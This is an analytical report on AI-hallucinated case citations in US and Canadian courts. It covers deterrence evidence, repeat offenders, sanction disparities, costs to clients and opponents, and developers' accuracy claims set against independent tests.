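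AI-assisted filings also seem to contain more citations. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints flagged as AI-written cited far more authorities than other complaints, and Liu and colleagues found that newer ChatGPT models put more citations in each document and drew them from less famous cases. If the error rate per citation stays constant, a filing with more citations is more likely to contain at least one error.

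The share of errors that reach the database must have grown too. Charlotin started it in April 2025, so he had to add the 2023 and 2024 cases retroactively. Volunteers now help him by setting alerts on legal databases for phrases such as "nonexistent cases". Opposing lawyers and judges' staff have learned what to look for, and some judges treat checking for false citations as a duty. In a New York appeal described in UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*, the presiding judge asked the opposing lawyer why he had not pointed out the false ones.

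Enforcement also adds entries, because a judge who sanctions someone usually writes an order. Stricter punishment would therefore raise the count at first even if conduct stayed the same.

Many errors still go unrecorded. In March 2025 a law professor searched Westlaw and found 11 opinions from the previous 30 days that mentioned AI-hallucinated material. But most American cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely appear on Westlaw, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025).

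Growth in AI use probably can't explain the whole rise. Between 2024 and 2025 the number of US entries grew 14-fold, while the share of complaints with AI text grew threefold. The remaining factor of nearly five must come from better detection and reporting, more errors per filing, or chance in a sample with only 7 flagged complaints in 2024 and 21 in 2025. Between 2025 and 2026 the growth rates were closer. Entries per month slightly more than doubled, and the share of complaints with AI text grew 1.7-fold. That would fit a jump in detection during 2025, when the database began and the problem became well known, after which the count mostly tracked AI use. It would not fit a sharp fall in errors per filing during 2026, unless detection was still improving quickly.

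The recorded cases are a small share of all litigation. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) calls the 719 cases then in the database arguably "just a drop in the ocean". More than 220 cases reached federal dockets in the first quarter of 2026, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, or roughly one for every 170 new federal civil cases in a typical quarter. This share is a poor measure of deterrence because the total includes cases filed by lawyers who never use AI. A better measure would be the share of AI-assisted filings that contain fabricated citations, but nobody has counted AI-assisted filings.

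Even the true error rate per AI-assisted filing would not isolate the effect of penalties, because the models also changed. The rate at which ChatGPT models invented citations fell and then rose again between 2023 and 2025. Penalties work if errors are rarer than they would have been without them, so penalties could be working even if the error rate is rising.

### Do people who have been caught do it again?

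The database is better evidence on general deterrence than on specific deterrence, but some offenders appear in it more than once. Judges often cite *HoosierVac*, a federal case from southern Indiana in which a lawyer cited nonexistent cases in three filings. In February 2025 a magistrate judge recommended a fine of $15,000, or $5,000 per filing, reasoning that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". The trial judge later set the fine at $6,000.

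The lawyer in *HoosierVac* made all three filings before any court punished him for them, so the case doesn't show that he ignored a penalty of his own. The lesser sanctions that had failed to deter him were imposed on other lawyers, which makes the case evidence about general deterrence. It also shows how a person who never checks can repeat an error simply because nobody has pointed it out.

Better examples involve people who erred again after a warning or a fine:

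- In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a defamation case against the founder of MyPillow, a Colorado federal judge fined the lead lawyer and his firm $3,000 in July 2025 over a filing with nearly thirty defective citations. In May 2026 the judge fined them another $5,000 because a later brief presented a trial court's decision as an appeals court's. The judge doubted that the new mistake was purely human.
- The Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer in April 2026 who had promised not to repeat an invented citation and then, as one justice noted, cited nonexistent cases in the very next sentence.
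- In *Xiong v. Wofford*, a California federal judge ordered a lawyer in January 2026 to tell the client and staff about two invented cases. In April the same case drew an order to explain three more.
- A self-represented litigant in Nevada cited a nonexistent case in a filing that a judge discussed in April 2025. A year later the court found four more in the same lawsuit and issued a warning.

Judges don't see the people who were fined and have checked every citation since, so they understandably conclude from repeat offenders that mild penalties fail. For the same reason, a list of repeat offenders can't show what share of those punished offend again. The database offers a rough clue, because Charlotin puts "(2)" after the name of a case that appears a second time. Of the 100 entries from January and April 2026 discussed earlier, 4 had this mark. That count can overstate repetition, because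 a second decision may concern the same filing, and understate it, because a lawyer who errs again in a different lawsuit gets no mark.

Comparing sanctioned lawyers with all lawyers would not show whether sanctions deter, even with a precise figure for repeat offenses. If 4% of sanctioned lawyers were caught again, that would far exceed the rate among lawyers in general, fewer than one in a thousand of whom appear in the database. But sanctioned lawyers were already using AI and had skipped the check at least once before the sanction, and judges and opponents now read their papers closely. Comparing lawyers who did much the same thing but received different penalties would be more informative.

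Some repeat offenders, like the lawyer in Alabama, had clearly learned that chatbots invent cases, so ignorance cannot explain their second error. The Alabama lawyer's failure may lie in office routine, and a bigger fine would help only if it made him change that routine. A repeat offence after only a warning, as in Nevada, does not show what a fine would have done.

### Studies that could measure the effect

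Random audits would measure the share of all briefs that cite invented cases. Researchers would draw briefs at random from court dockets, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and look up every citation. Repeating the audit each year would show whether that share was rising or falling. Running an AI-text detector on the same briefs would separate changes in how often filers use AI from changes in how carefully they check citations. The audit should include briefs from before late 2022, since Liu and colleagues found citation errors in some of those too, and ordinary mistakes should not be attributed to chatbots.

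The work is large but feasible. If 2% of briefs contain an invented case, researchers would need about 2,300 briefs from each of the two years to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1%. At 20 citations per brief, that is 46,000 citations for each year, which would take about 1,500 hours to check at two minutes each. Software could do most of the first pass, because the best system Liu and colleagues tested reliably detected nonexistent cases and mismatched names, though it performed poorly on quotations. People would then need to check only the flagged citations and a sample of the rest.

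No such audit of briefs appears to exist. Shah and Levy came closest by randomly sampling complaints, but they tested only for AI-generated text and left the extent of hallucinated citations to future work.

Comparing courts before and after a publicised order would come closer to measuring the penalty's effect. For example, audits might find invented cases in 3% of briefs in the federal court in northern Alabama before the order in *Johnson v. Dunn* and 2% after it, while the rate in similar courts elsewhere fell from 3% to 2.5%. The order's apparent effect would then be the extra drop of half a percentage point in northern Alabama. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced all the courts, such as a new model or a national news story.

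The comparison has to use audited briefs instead of sanctions orders, because a famous order also makes local judges and opponents more alert, which would raise the number of recorded cases even if errors were falling. Even with audited briefs, the measured effect would be too small, because lawyers everywhere read about *Johnson v. Dunn* and the comparison courts were therefore partly exposed to the same threat. Researchers could reduce this problem by studying orders that only local news outlets covered. Courts also tend to issue a severe order after a run of bad cases, so some improvement would probably follow even without the order.

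To test specific deterrence, researchers could instead compare lawyers who drew strict judges with lawyers who drew lenient ones. Many federal courts assign cases to judges at random, and the files from the 1980s showed that judges in the same court can differ greatly in how often they sanction. The two groups of lawyers should be similar on average, so a later difference in their error rates would reflect the penalty. But if 5% of leniently treated lawyers erred again and strict treatment halved that share, researchers would need about 900 lawyers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The database held only 587 US entries involving lawyers in October 2026, spread over many courts, and researchers would have to audit the lawyers' later filings themselves.

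Judges could also run a randomized experiment. Some courts, chosen at random, would announce that clerks will check every citation in a random tenth of briefs, and researchers would compare error rates there with those in the other courts. Because lawyers in the chosen courts would know their chance of being caught, the experiment would test the criminological claim that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, which no comparison of fines can do. No court appears to have tried it.

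### Penalties outside court

Institutions other than courts also punish unchecked AI output. Scientific American reports that journalists, software developers, academic researchers and government consultants have also been caught out by AI errors, and that some journalists lost their jobs. In May 2026 a writer admitted that their book about AI and truth contained more than half a dozen fabricated or misattributed quotations. These are single incidents, and no published study appears to have measured whether dismissals, retractions or bans reduced such errors.

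The closest measured result concerns warnings. Researchers at Boston University told students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then gave them both kinds of task. Students warned about the summaries were significantly more likely to verify them. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and some students said they already trusted the tool for mathematics or had run short of time. Unlike most experiments on reliance, this one recorded whether people checked. But no student faced a penalty for not checking, so it shows only that information can increase verification on some tasks.

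Academic publishing would be a better place than the courts to measure the effect of penalties for invented references. Journals publish every accepted paper with a complete reference list, so researchers know how many papers there are and can search for each reference in public indexes without waiting for somebody to complain. If one publisher began to ban authors who cite nonexistent works and a similar publisher did not, researchers could estimate the ban's effect on published papers by comparing the two publishers' reference lists before and after the change. They would still have to separate the effect of authors becoming more careful from that of editors beginning to screen submissions, for instance by checking the manuscripts as first submitted.

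## Who is punished for AI errors now, and at what cost?

No study has yet measured whether penalties reduce fabricated citations, but court orders record whom judges punish. They also give some idea of what the disputes cost. People who never filed anything false bear part of that cost.

### Small firms and plaintiffs' lawyers

The most detailed breakdown of the lawyers is Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, from Stanford University. Pfefferkorn started with the US entries in Damien Charlotin's database on October 9, 2025. Removing self-represented litigants and a duplicate left 114 cases in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that AI had caused or probably caused. The orders ran from June 2023 to October 7, 2025. Pfefferkorn read them to see which side had filed the errors, then looked up the size of each law firm, sometimes guessing that a lawyer without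 a website worked alone.

| Size of firm | Firms and offices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26 to 100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
| More than 100 lawyers | 7 | 5.4% |
| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

Ninety percent of the firms had 25 lawyers or fewer. The plaintiff's side filed the errors in 64 of the 114 cases (56%) and the defendant's side in 35 (31%). The other 15 were matters such as bankruptcies, which don't divide neatly into plaintiff and defendant. Five lawyers, all from solo or small practices, accounted for 12 of the cases, and one of them appeared in four cases within 30 days.

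Only 34 of the orders identified the AI tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. Most records still omitted the tool in October 2026, when Vaquill counted 587 US lawyer entries and only 117 named one. ChatGPT is therefore the most common tool among cases where a judge learned which one was used, but this may reflect what lawyers admit to as much as what they use.

Pfefferkorn concludes that the typical case involves a small or solo practice using ChatGPT for a plaintiff. That doesn't show that such lawyers make more errors per brief, because small practices also dominate the American legal profession. If three-quarters of the lawyers who file briefs worked in firms of 25 or fewer, their 90% share of the sample would mean they were about three times as likely to appear in it as lawyers in larger firms. If nine-tenths did, the two groups would be equally likely to appear. The findings on firm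 size and on plaintiffs probably overlap, since individuals who sue a company often hire a small firm while the company hires a bigger one.

If small firms do err more often, one reason may be that they use AI more, because a lawyer without junior colleagues has the most to gain from a drafting tool. Rodriguez cites a 2025 survey in which 54% of lawyers at private US firms used generative AI at work, but that overall figure doesn't show whether small firms use it more than large ones.

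The price of the main legal databases could explain why a lawyer at a small firm turns to a chatbot, as Steven Schwartz did in *Mata*, but it hardly explains why the lawyer files an invented case, since anyone can look up a case on CourtListener for free. Paying for a database doesn't prevent errors either. Westlaw's AI tools appeared in 6 of Pfefferkorn's 34 orders and Lexis's in 3. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that in October 2026 a federal court dealt with filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

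Small firms also have fewer people to catch a mistake, and in a solo practice nobody but the drafter reads the brief before the judge does. Pfefferkorn notes that heavy caseloads and limited support were problems long before AI, and this seems the most plausible of the explanations. But having several lawyers on a case doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the brief, as two of the cases below show.

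Finally, small firms may get caught more often because a company's lawyers, often paid by the hour, have the time and motive to check an opponent's citations. But Rodriguez found that judges usually raise the problem themselves, and a judge reads both sides' briefs. Large firms do appear in the newer cases, and *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) mentions false citations in filings by prominent firms as recently as April 2026. Nobody seems to have repeated Pfefferkorn's count since then, and Vaquill notes that the database does not record firm size.

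### Similar errors, different penalties

Lawyers who make similar mistakes can receive very different penalties. The table compares four who drafted filings with invented cases and did not check them.

| Case | Invented cases | Fine on the drafter | Other consequences for the drafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, Wyoming, February 2025 | 8 | $3,000 | Lost permission to appear in the case |
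| *Johnson v. Dunn*, Alabama, July 2025 | 5 | None | Removal from the case, public reprimand, referral to the state bar |
| *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research*, Oklahoma, October 2025 | 14 | $3,000 | Public reprimand |
| *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, Mississippi, June 2026 (plaintiff's lawyer) | 2 | $2,500 | Removal from the case, two-year ban from the court, referral to state bars |

The Oklahoma lawyer filed seven times as many invented cases as the Mississippi lawyer, along with 14 other false or misquoted authorities, and stayed on the case. In *Mattox* (2025), a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma noted that judges had no uniform standard for these decisions and wrote his own three-part test. It covers whether the lawyer verified the citations, whether the lawyer was candid once the errors came to light, and whether colleagues supervised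 the work.

In that case, the judge first considered fining the drafter $10,000 to $15,000, then reduced the fine to $3,000 because the lawyer accepted responsibility and showed remorse. Yet when the defendants' lawyers reported on July 29 that they could not find several cases, the lawyer asked to correct "clerical and formatting errors", and he admitted using ChatGPT only when the judge questioned him in September. The judge held that the lawyer had breached his duty of candor but also credited him for candor, so the reduction mostly rewarded his behavior at the hearing.

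In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) looked for the same pattern in 100 of the most recent resolved US cases involving lawyers in Charlotin's database. The seriousness of the original error mattered most, and nearly every highly material error led to a serious consequence. Serious consequences were also much more common when the lawyer gave a misleading explanation, blamed someone else, repeated the misconduct or introduced new inaccuracies, and much less common when the lawyer promptly admitted the error.

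The link between evasiveness and heavier penalties is a correlation, and part of it may come from Feldman's sources. Feldman learned about each lawyer's conduct mostly from the judge's order, and a judge who imposes a heavy penalty has reason to describe the lawyer's evasions in detail. Lawyers who admit an error quickly may also have made smaller errors. But some judges say directly that candor affects the penalty. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

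Reducing penalties for lawyers who admit their errors gives them a reason to correct false citations before a judge relies on them. It also lowers the expected penalty for not checking, because a lawyer can plan to apologize if caught. The reduction does the most good when it goes to lawyers who report an error before anyone else notices it. If judges give the same reduction to those who confess at the hearing, lawyers who correct their errors early get no additional benefit.

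Money can also affect whether a firm is sanctioned. Gordon Rees, a large firm, voluntarily paid more than $55,000 toward its opponents' fees over false citations in an Alabama bankruptcy case, and the judge did not sanction it, according to ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees*. Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* reports that the firm paid days before the hearing, and that the lawyer responsible was publicly reprimanded and had to send the reprimand to all her current clients. The firm paid far more than most sanctioned lawyers do, but a solo lawyer with the same case would have had to find that sum alone.

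### People without lawyers

Pfefferkorn left out 160 entries about self-represented litigants, more than the 114 about lawyers. By October 2026, self-represented litigants accounted for 885 of the 1,492 US entries, by Vaquill's count. They seldom have to pay sanctions. In March 2026, *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) found at least 24 in the database with monetary sanctions. The database held about 340 US entries on self-represented litigants from before 2026, so roughly 7% or fewer had to pay. Among lawyers, 158 of 587 entries (27%) list a dollar amount.

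Oscar Brownfield's case is a typical example of leniency. Brownfield, a substitute teacher and wrestling coach in Oklahoma who was suing his school district, cited invented cases when he asked the judge to punish the district's lawyers. The district sought $7,000 for its lawyers' time on the request. According to Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026), the judge fined him $500 and warned him of a harsher penalty next time. Court filings indicate that Brownfield had already paid $1,800, more than three times the fine, for a certificate course on hallucinations and ethical AI.

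New York state judges have also been lenient with self-represented litigants who make AI errors. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that six of at least 13 cases from the previous year involved self-represented litigants, none of whom received a large fine. Judges allow for these litigants' lack of legal training and try not to price them out of court. But in March 2026 a California appeals court held in *Sheerer v. Panas* that the state's decisions against AI hallucinations apply equally to self-represented litigants, according to California Attorney's Fees' *First District Court Of Appeal Publishes Opinion Informing In Pro Per Litigants*.

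The large awards involve more than false citations. In December 2025 a California federal judge ordered a man suing the internet registry ICANN over single-letter domain names to pay more than $66,000, about a third of what the other side's lawyers requested. He had filed duplicate motions and kept citing fake cases after apologizing for them. Charlotin told Strom that many of the self-represented people whom judges fine are also vexatious litigants, who sue repeatedly without good grounds. The penalty didn't stop the man suing ICANN, who appealed with a 456-page brief that included at least two of the motions the judge had faulted.

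Fines also understate what a self-represented litigant can lose. On June 14, 2023, eight days before the ruling in *Mata*, a Maine court dismissed a self-represented person's complaint against the mortgage company Fannie Mae and awarded legal fees and costs. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists two invented cases and a misrepresented exhibit in that dispute. Losing a claim can cost far more than the $5,000 that Schwartz, his colleague and their firm paid in total.

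*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* suggests that self-represented people might get more false answers from the same chatbot, because they describe their problems in everyday language and may start from a mistaken idea of the law, which the model then builds on. Nobody has tested this on real litigants. Liu and colleagues cite court decisions that describe self-represented litigants as often unaware that AI can invent cases and unable to use the commercial databases.

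### Judges' errors and the opponent's duty to check

Judges make these errors too. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, a study of public defenders first released in 2025, cites a tracker that listed 16 judges, 509 lawyers and 803 self-represented litigants as of April 2026. Rule 11 covers people who present papers to a court, so it doesn't apply to a judge's own order. The usual remedy is an appeal, which the losing party must pay for.

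A California dispute over visits to a pet dog shows how a client can suffer for his lawyer's failure to spot fake cases cited by the other side. A lawyer for Leslie Ann Munoz cited two invented cases in a letter refusing to share the dog with her former partner, Joan Pablo Torres Campos. Torres's lawyer answered the letter without noticing, then drafted a proposed order that cited the cases as real, and the trial judge adopted it. In March 2026 the appeals court agreed that the judge had been wrong to rely on them, but held that Torres had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had drafted the order.

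ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* describes this ruling as the strictest so far in a growing line. The trend began in September 2025 with *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025), 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were false. The court found the appeal frivolous but refused to award the other side legal fees, partly because that side's lawyers had not reported the false citations. Two months later a Minnesota judge called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not looked up his opponent's cases, but did not punish him.

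Expecting lawyers to check the other side's cases makes sense as a deterrent because it raises the chance of detection. Refusing fees also gives lawyers who hope to recover their costs a reason to check. April Dawson, a law school dean who follows these rulings, argues that a good lawyer should be reading the other side's cases anyway.

Thomas Wilkinson, who sits on the American Bar Association's ethics committee, calls it a "slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own papers are accurate. Checking also takes the filer less work than it takes an opponent who starts from nothing, because the filer has already chosen the cases and ought to have read them. Liu and colleagues cite several courts that consider opponents, clerks and judges badly placed to do this work.

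In the Mississippi case in the table, neither side checked the citations. Tom Withers, a lawyer, was suing the city of Aberdeen over legal fees. In late 2025 the judge, Sharion Aycock, could not find six of the cases cited in three filings. The city's lawyers had cited four of them and Withers's lawyers had cited two. Both lead lawyers had filed AI output without verifying it, and both local lawyers had allowed their signatures on papers they had not read. None of the four noticed the problem in either side's filings until Aycock ordered them to explain.

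In June 2026, Judge Aycock of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi fined the two lead lawyers in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* $2,500 and $3,500 and the two local lawyers $1,000 each, and removed all four from the case. The city's lead lawyer had ignored her own firm's rule that every AI result must be verified. Withers's lead lawyer said she hadn't known that AI could invent cases, but Aycock did not believe her. In March 2026, two months after apologizing in Aycock's courtroom, Withers's lead lawyer had filed two papers with invented authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy case. No court had fined her by then, and a public hearing and an apology were apparently not enough to make her check.

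### What the disputes cost

The best measure of cost is what opponents bill for dealing with false citations, although they have a reason to bill high. The amounts vary widely.

| Case | Opponent's fees | Work involved |
|---|---|---|
| Suit against Tesla, Florida | $1,096 requested | More than 5 hours |
| *Fang v. Hechalou*, California | $4,837 claimed | About 10 hours |
| *Mattox*, Oklahoma | $23,495.90 awarded | 11 faulty filings and the hearings that followed |
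| *Heimkes*, Alabama | $55,597 awarded | 218.9 hours |
| *ByoPlanet*, Florida | $85,567.75 awarded | Filings across eight related cases |

The smaller sums are probably closer to the usual cost. Internetcases' *Tesla awarded sanctions where opposing party cited AI-generated cases in discovery briefing* describes Tesla's lawyers reviewing false citations, drafting a motion to strike and answering another motion. In *Yi Sheng Fang et al. v. Hechalou US LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025), the work was research and part of one brief. The median among US lawyer entries with a dollar figure in Charlotin's database is $3,000, counting both fines and fee awards.

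The Alabama case is the most informative because it also gives a rough measure of the judge's work. A lawyer in a dispute with a condominium association filed invented and misdescribed cases after a trial, then failed to explain them fully in response to two orders. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$55K Sanctions Related in Part to AI-Hallucination-Filled Court Filings* (2026), the judge accepted the defendants' 218.9 hours as reasonable because his court had spent a similar amount of time checking citations, drafting orders and reading the lawyer's replies. Together, the defendants and the court spent about 440 hours, or eleven weeks of full-time work for one person. The defendants were reimbursed for their hours, but the public paid for the court's time.

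In *Mattox*, the judge also struck out all eleven filings and gave the plaintiffs 60 days to replace them. He ordered two law firms to split the defendants' legal fees equally, including one that had referred the case and reviewed nothing. The local lawyer, who had joined "as a favor" and never read the filings, paid no money but lost the right to sponsor out-of-state lawyers in that court for a year.

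Some cases over AI errors have led to further disputes about the lawyer's conduct or the penalty, much like the "satellite litigation" that lawyers complained about in the 1980s. NexLaw's *The $86,000 AI Sanction* (2026) reports that the *ByoPlanet* lawyer learned in April 2025 that his citations were false, then filed seven more papers with invented material, including his response to the order asking why he should not be punished. Law360's *Byoplanet International, LLC v. Knecht* (2025) reports that after the judge awarded fees, two of the opponents went back to court because he had missed a 90-day deadline to pay them $36,663. In *Miller v. Regions Bank*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama first considered a solo lawyer's misuse of AI, then also considered whether he was in contempt and had obstructed the proceedings.

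These totals combine the work of finding and answering false citations, which is necessary whether or not a judge punishes anyone, with the hearings, apologies and fee disputes that arise only because a penalty is at stake. The published figures rarely separate the two. In Mississippi, the delay came mainly from the penalty process. Aycock cancelled a trial set for March 23, 2026, and paused the case until August so that both sides could find new lawyers. The six false citations delayed the case for about eight months from her first order.

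### Clients who lose their cases

Rule 11 shields clients from fines for their lawyers' baseless legal arguments, but other sanctions still affect them. Aycock acknowledged that removing all four lawyers left both sides without representation, but held that the seriousness of the misconduct outweighed this hardship. Withers had 60 days to find a new lawyer or say he would represent himself, and would otherwise lose his case.

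In *ByoPlanet*, a company that sold disinfectant sprayers had four of its lawsuits dismissed over its lawyer's filings. The Alabama Supreme Court dismissed an appeal by two people whose lawyer had cited dozens of nonexistent or misrepresented cases and quotations, and ordered the lawyer to pay $17,200, WFTV reports. In a California wage case, the lawyer had to pay only $250, but the judge also threw out his motion to approve a settlement and did not let him refile it. *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (Maatman, Noelle and Underwood, 2026) describes the result as a delay for the whole group of workers.

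Dismissing a case over a lawyer's AI errors deters lawyers partly by harming a client who did nothing wrong. The client may be able to sue the lawyer for malpractice, but that requires another lawyer and another case. Fines, training and removal from the case put more of the burden on the lawyer who skipped the check, although a client whose lawyer is removed still has to pay a new one to learn the case.

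### Who might stop using AI, or stop suing

If lawyers give up useful tools for fear of a fine, their clients may pay for more hours of work. There is little evidence that this happens. Some lawyers have banned AI in their offices after a sanction, and the judge in *Mattox* required the replacement filings to be written without generative AI, apart from uses his guidelines allow. But no published survey appears to have asked lawyers whether the threat of sanctions has made them avoid AI, as Hess asked in 1990 about whether it had made them drop claims. The use of AI in court filings has also grown since *Mata*, so any drop caused by sanctions has been too small to reverse the trend.

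Small practices are probably the most likely to be put off using AI tools by the threat of penalties, just as they were more likely to decline cases under the 1983 rule. This is conjecture, because solo lawyers today could respond by looking up every citation and continuing to use the tools.

Many people without lawyers might not sue at all without AI. *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (eDiscovery Today, 2026), which summarizes the study by Shah and Levy, reports that self-represented federal suits rose from about 23,000 a year before ChatGPT to 41,490 in 2025. Some of the growth comes from people using AI much as its advocates hope. The Decoder describes online guides that advised applicants with stalled green card and citizenship cases to draft a complaint with Microsoft Copilot and pay a freelance lawyer $150 to review it. Fear of a penalty may have kept some people from filing, which total filings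 can't show, but it didn't stop the rise.

Self-represented plaintiffs are filing more suits, but their chance of winning has not improved. Judges dismissed about 60% of their cases before AI and 63% afterwards, the share that settled rose from 20% to 23%, and fewer than 1% of plaintiffs won in either period. But because there are many more suits, the number of settlements could roughly double. If 23% of the 2025 suits settle, there will be about 9,500 settlements, compared with 4,600 in a typical year before ChatGPT. Some of those plaintiffs will receive money they deserved and would not otherwise have sought, and others will be paid because settling was cheaper than fighting.

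The case for penalties rests mainly on that second possibility. Leniency toward one side burdens the other. A partner at the employment firm Fisher Phillips told Strom that suits by self-represented people, most of whom she suspects use AI, cost 10% to 15% more to defend than typical employment claims. Another defense lawyer said that replies to her filings arrived within an hour. Both lawyers are paid to oppose such plaintiffs, and neither figure comes from a study, but the hours spent in the Alabama case show that false citations can take up a great deal of time. Other people's cases wait while a judge checks them.

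The opponent may have no lawyer, as when two people represent themselves or a tenant faces a landlord's lawyer who has cited invented cases. An opponent who doesn't know that free legal databases exist has little chance of discovering the error and would depend on the judge to find it.

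## Does punishing users draw attention away from developers?

False citations have led to fines, legal fees and lost cases for the lawyers and litigants who filed them, and have also harmed their clients and opponents. No court appears to have ordered the company behind a chatbot to pay for one. Some critics think this is partly because punishing the filer makes the matter look settled, so nobody asks why the tool invented the citation.

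The claim combines two ideas, and either can be true without the other. The first is that judges, regulators and journalists have limited time and spend it on users. The second is that a company that never pays for its tool's errors has less reason to reduce them or tone down its advertising. For example, a company could be in the news every day and still have weak incentives to do either if the law offered no way to make it pay.

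### Blame and the nearest human

The best-known name for this idea is "moral crumple zone", from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) studied high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as EPIC, an organization of ethnographers, summarizes her work. Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, a repost of an Observer newspaper column, lists the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France plane and the safety driver in an Uber test car, all of whom had limited control over what the automated system did.

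Limited control is central to Elish's concept, so it fits some chatbot users better than others. A safety driver may have seconds to take over. A lawyer usually has days to check citations in a free database, and so has almost complete control over whether an invented case reaches the court, though none over whether the chatbot invents it. A self-represented litigant who doesn't know that chatbots make up cases is much closer to the operators Elish describes.

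*The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026), in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine, counts 249 fictitious citations in 138 Canadian decisions between January 2024 and April 13, 2026. People without lawyers submitted them in 113 of those decisions (82%). There were 7 such decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025, and 51 in 2026 up to April 13. The article argues that courts have put everyone on notice except the companies whose products generate the fictitious cases. It says those companies have responded only with a small line at the bottom of the screen warning that AI can make mistakes.

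The rising count doesn't prove that penalties on users have failed, for the reasons that apply to the US database. A judge can sanction only the people who appear in the case, so a US judge who blamed OpenAI for an invented case would still have no power under Rule 11 to fine it. Only a separate lawsuit, a regulator or a legislature can hold the company accountable. The absence of developers from these decisions therefore doesn't show that judges have overlooked them. Better evidence of inattention is that most US orders don't name the tool a litigant used, though judges could easily ask.

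### What developers control

Users can only catch errors, while developers can change how often errors occur and how easy they are to spot. Developers choose whether training rewards a model for guessing, whether the model searches a case-law database before answering, whether each citation comes with a link, and what the warnings and advertisements say.

*Commit or Abstain?*, released in October 2026, shows how much one of these choices can matter. It tested models on 5,314 passages from American court opinions, each citing an earlier case. Models had to pick which of several holdings (a court's rulings on points of law) the cited case stood for. In 1,670 passages, the researcher replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". Six generative models, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, still picked a holding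 in 38% to 86% of those passages.

The researcher then paired Gemini with a small "decision model", which returns a probability for each option and writes no text. Accepting Gemini's answer only when the two models agreed cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% of passages and raised the cost by about 1%. But the system unnecessarily sent more passages to a person (12.7%, up from 3.0%), because the models sometimes disagreed when the right holding was among the options.

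The exercise was multiple choice and used mostly cheap models with little reasoning, so the rates would differ for a company's best model drafting a whole brief. Still, the result suggests that a developer can remove many wrong citations with little extra computing if it is willing to show users more "please check this" messages. Users who want quick, confident answers may dislike those messages, so a company has a commercial reason to leave them out.

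### What companies promised and what tests found

In October 2023, four months after the *Mata* ruling, LexisNexis launched its Lexis+ AI research tool, promising "hallucination-free linked legal citations". In the same announcement, it said more cautiously that the tool "minimizes the risk of invented content". Competitors made similar claims. Casetext, a legal-research company, said its product "does not make up facts". In February 2024, an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and bought Casetext for $650 million, said that searching a legal database before answering cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

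Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) and found the 17% to 33% error rates that UNC Law Library cites. They wrote 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that nobody could accuse them of choosing questions that made the tools fail. They scored every answer by hand, counting it as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.

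| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete or refused | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a database. LexisNexis could also defend its slogan in a narrow sense, because its links lead to real documents, but users are unlikely to read it that way. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered a real case decided by a different judge. Magesh and colleagues point out that if linking to real documents were enough, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would be hallucination-free.

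Errors that remain even when a citation's link works also take the longest to find, because the reader has to open the case and understand it. They are common in court. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database in October 2026 (42%) involved a real authority cited for something it does not support.

These test results are dated, because Magesh and colleagues ran their questions between March and May 2024 and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon afterwards. The questions were also deliberately hard, so the rates don't describe everyday research. But lawyers could not easily have learned the real rates for themselves. Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to its main tool three times and granted it only after they had published their first results. LexisNexis's terms forbid automated queries.

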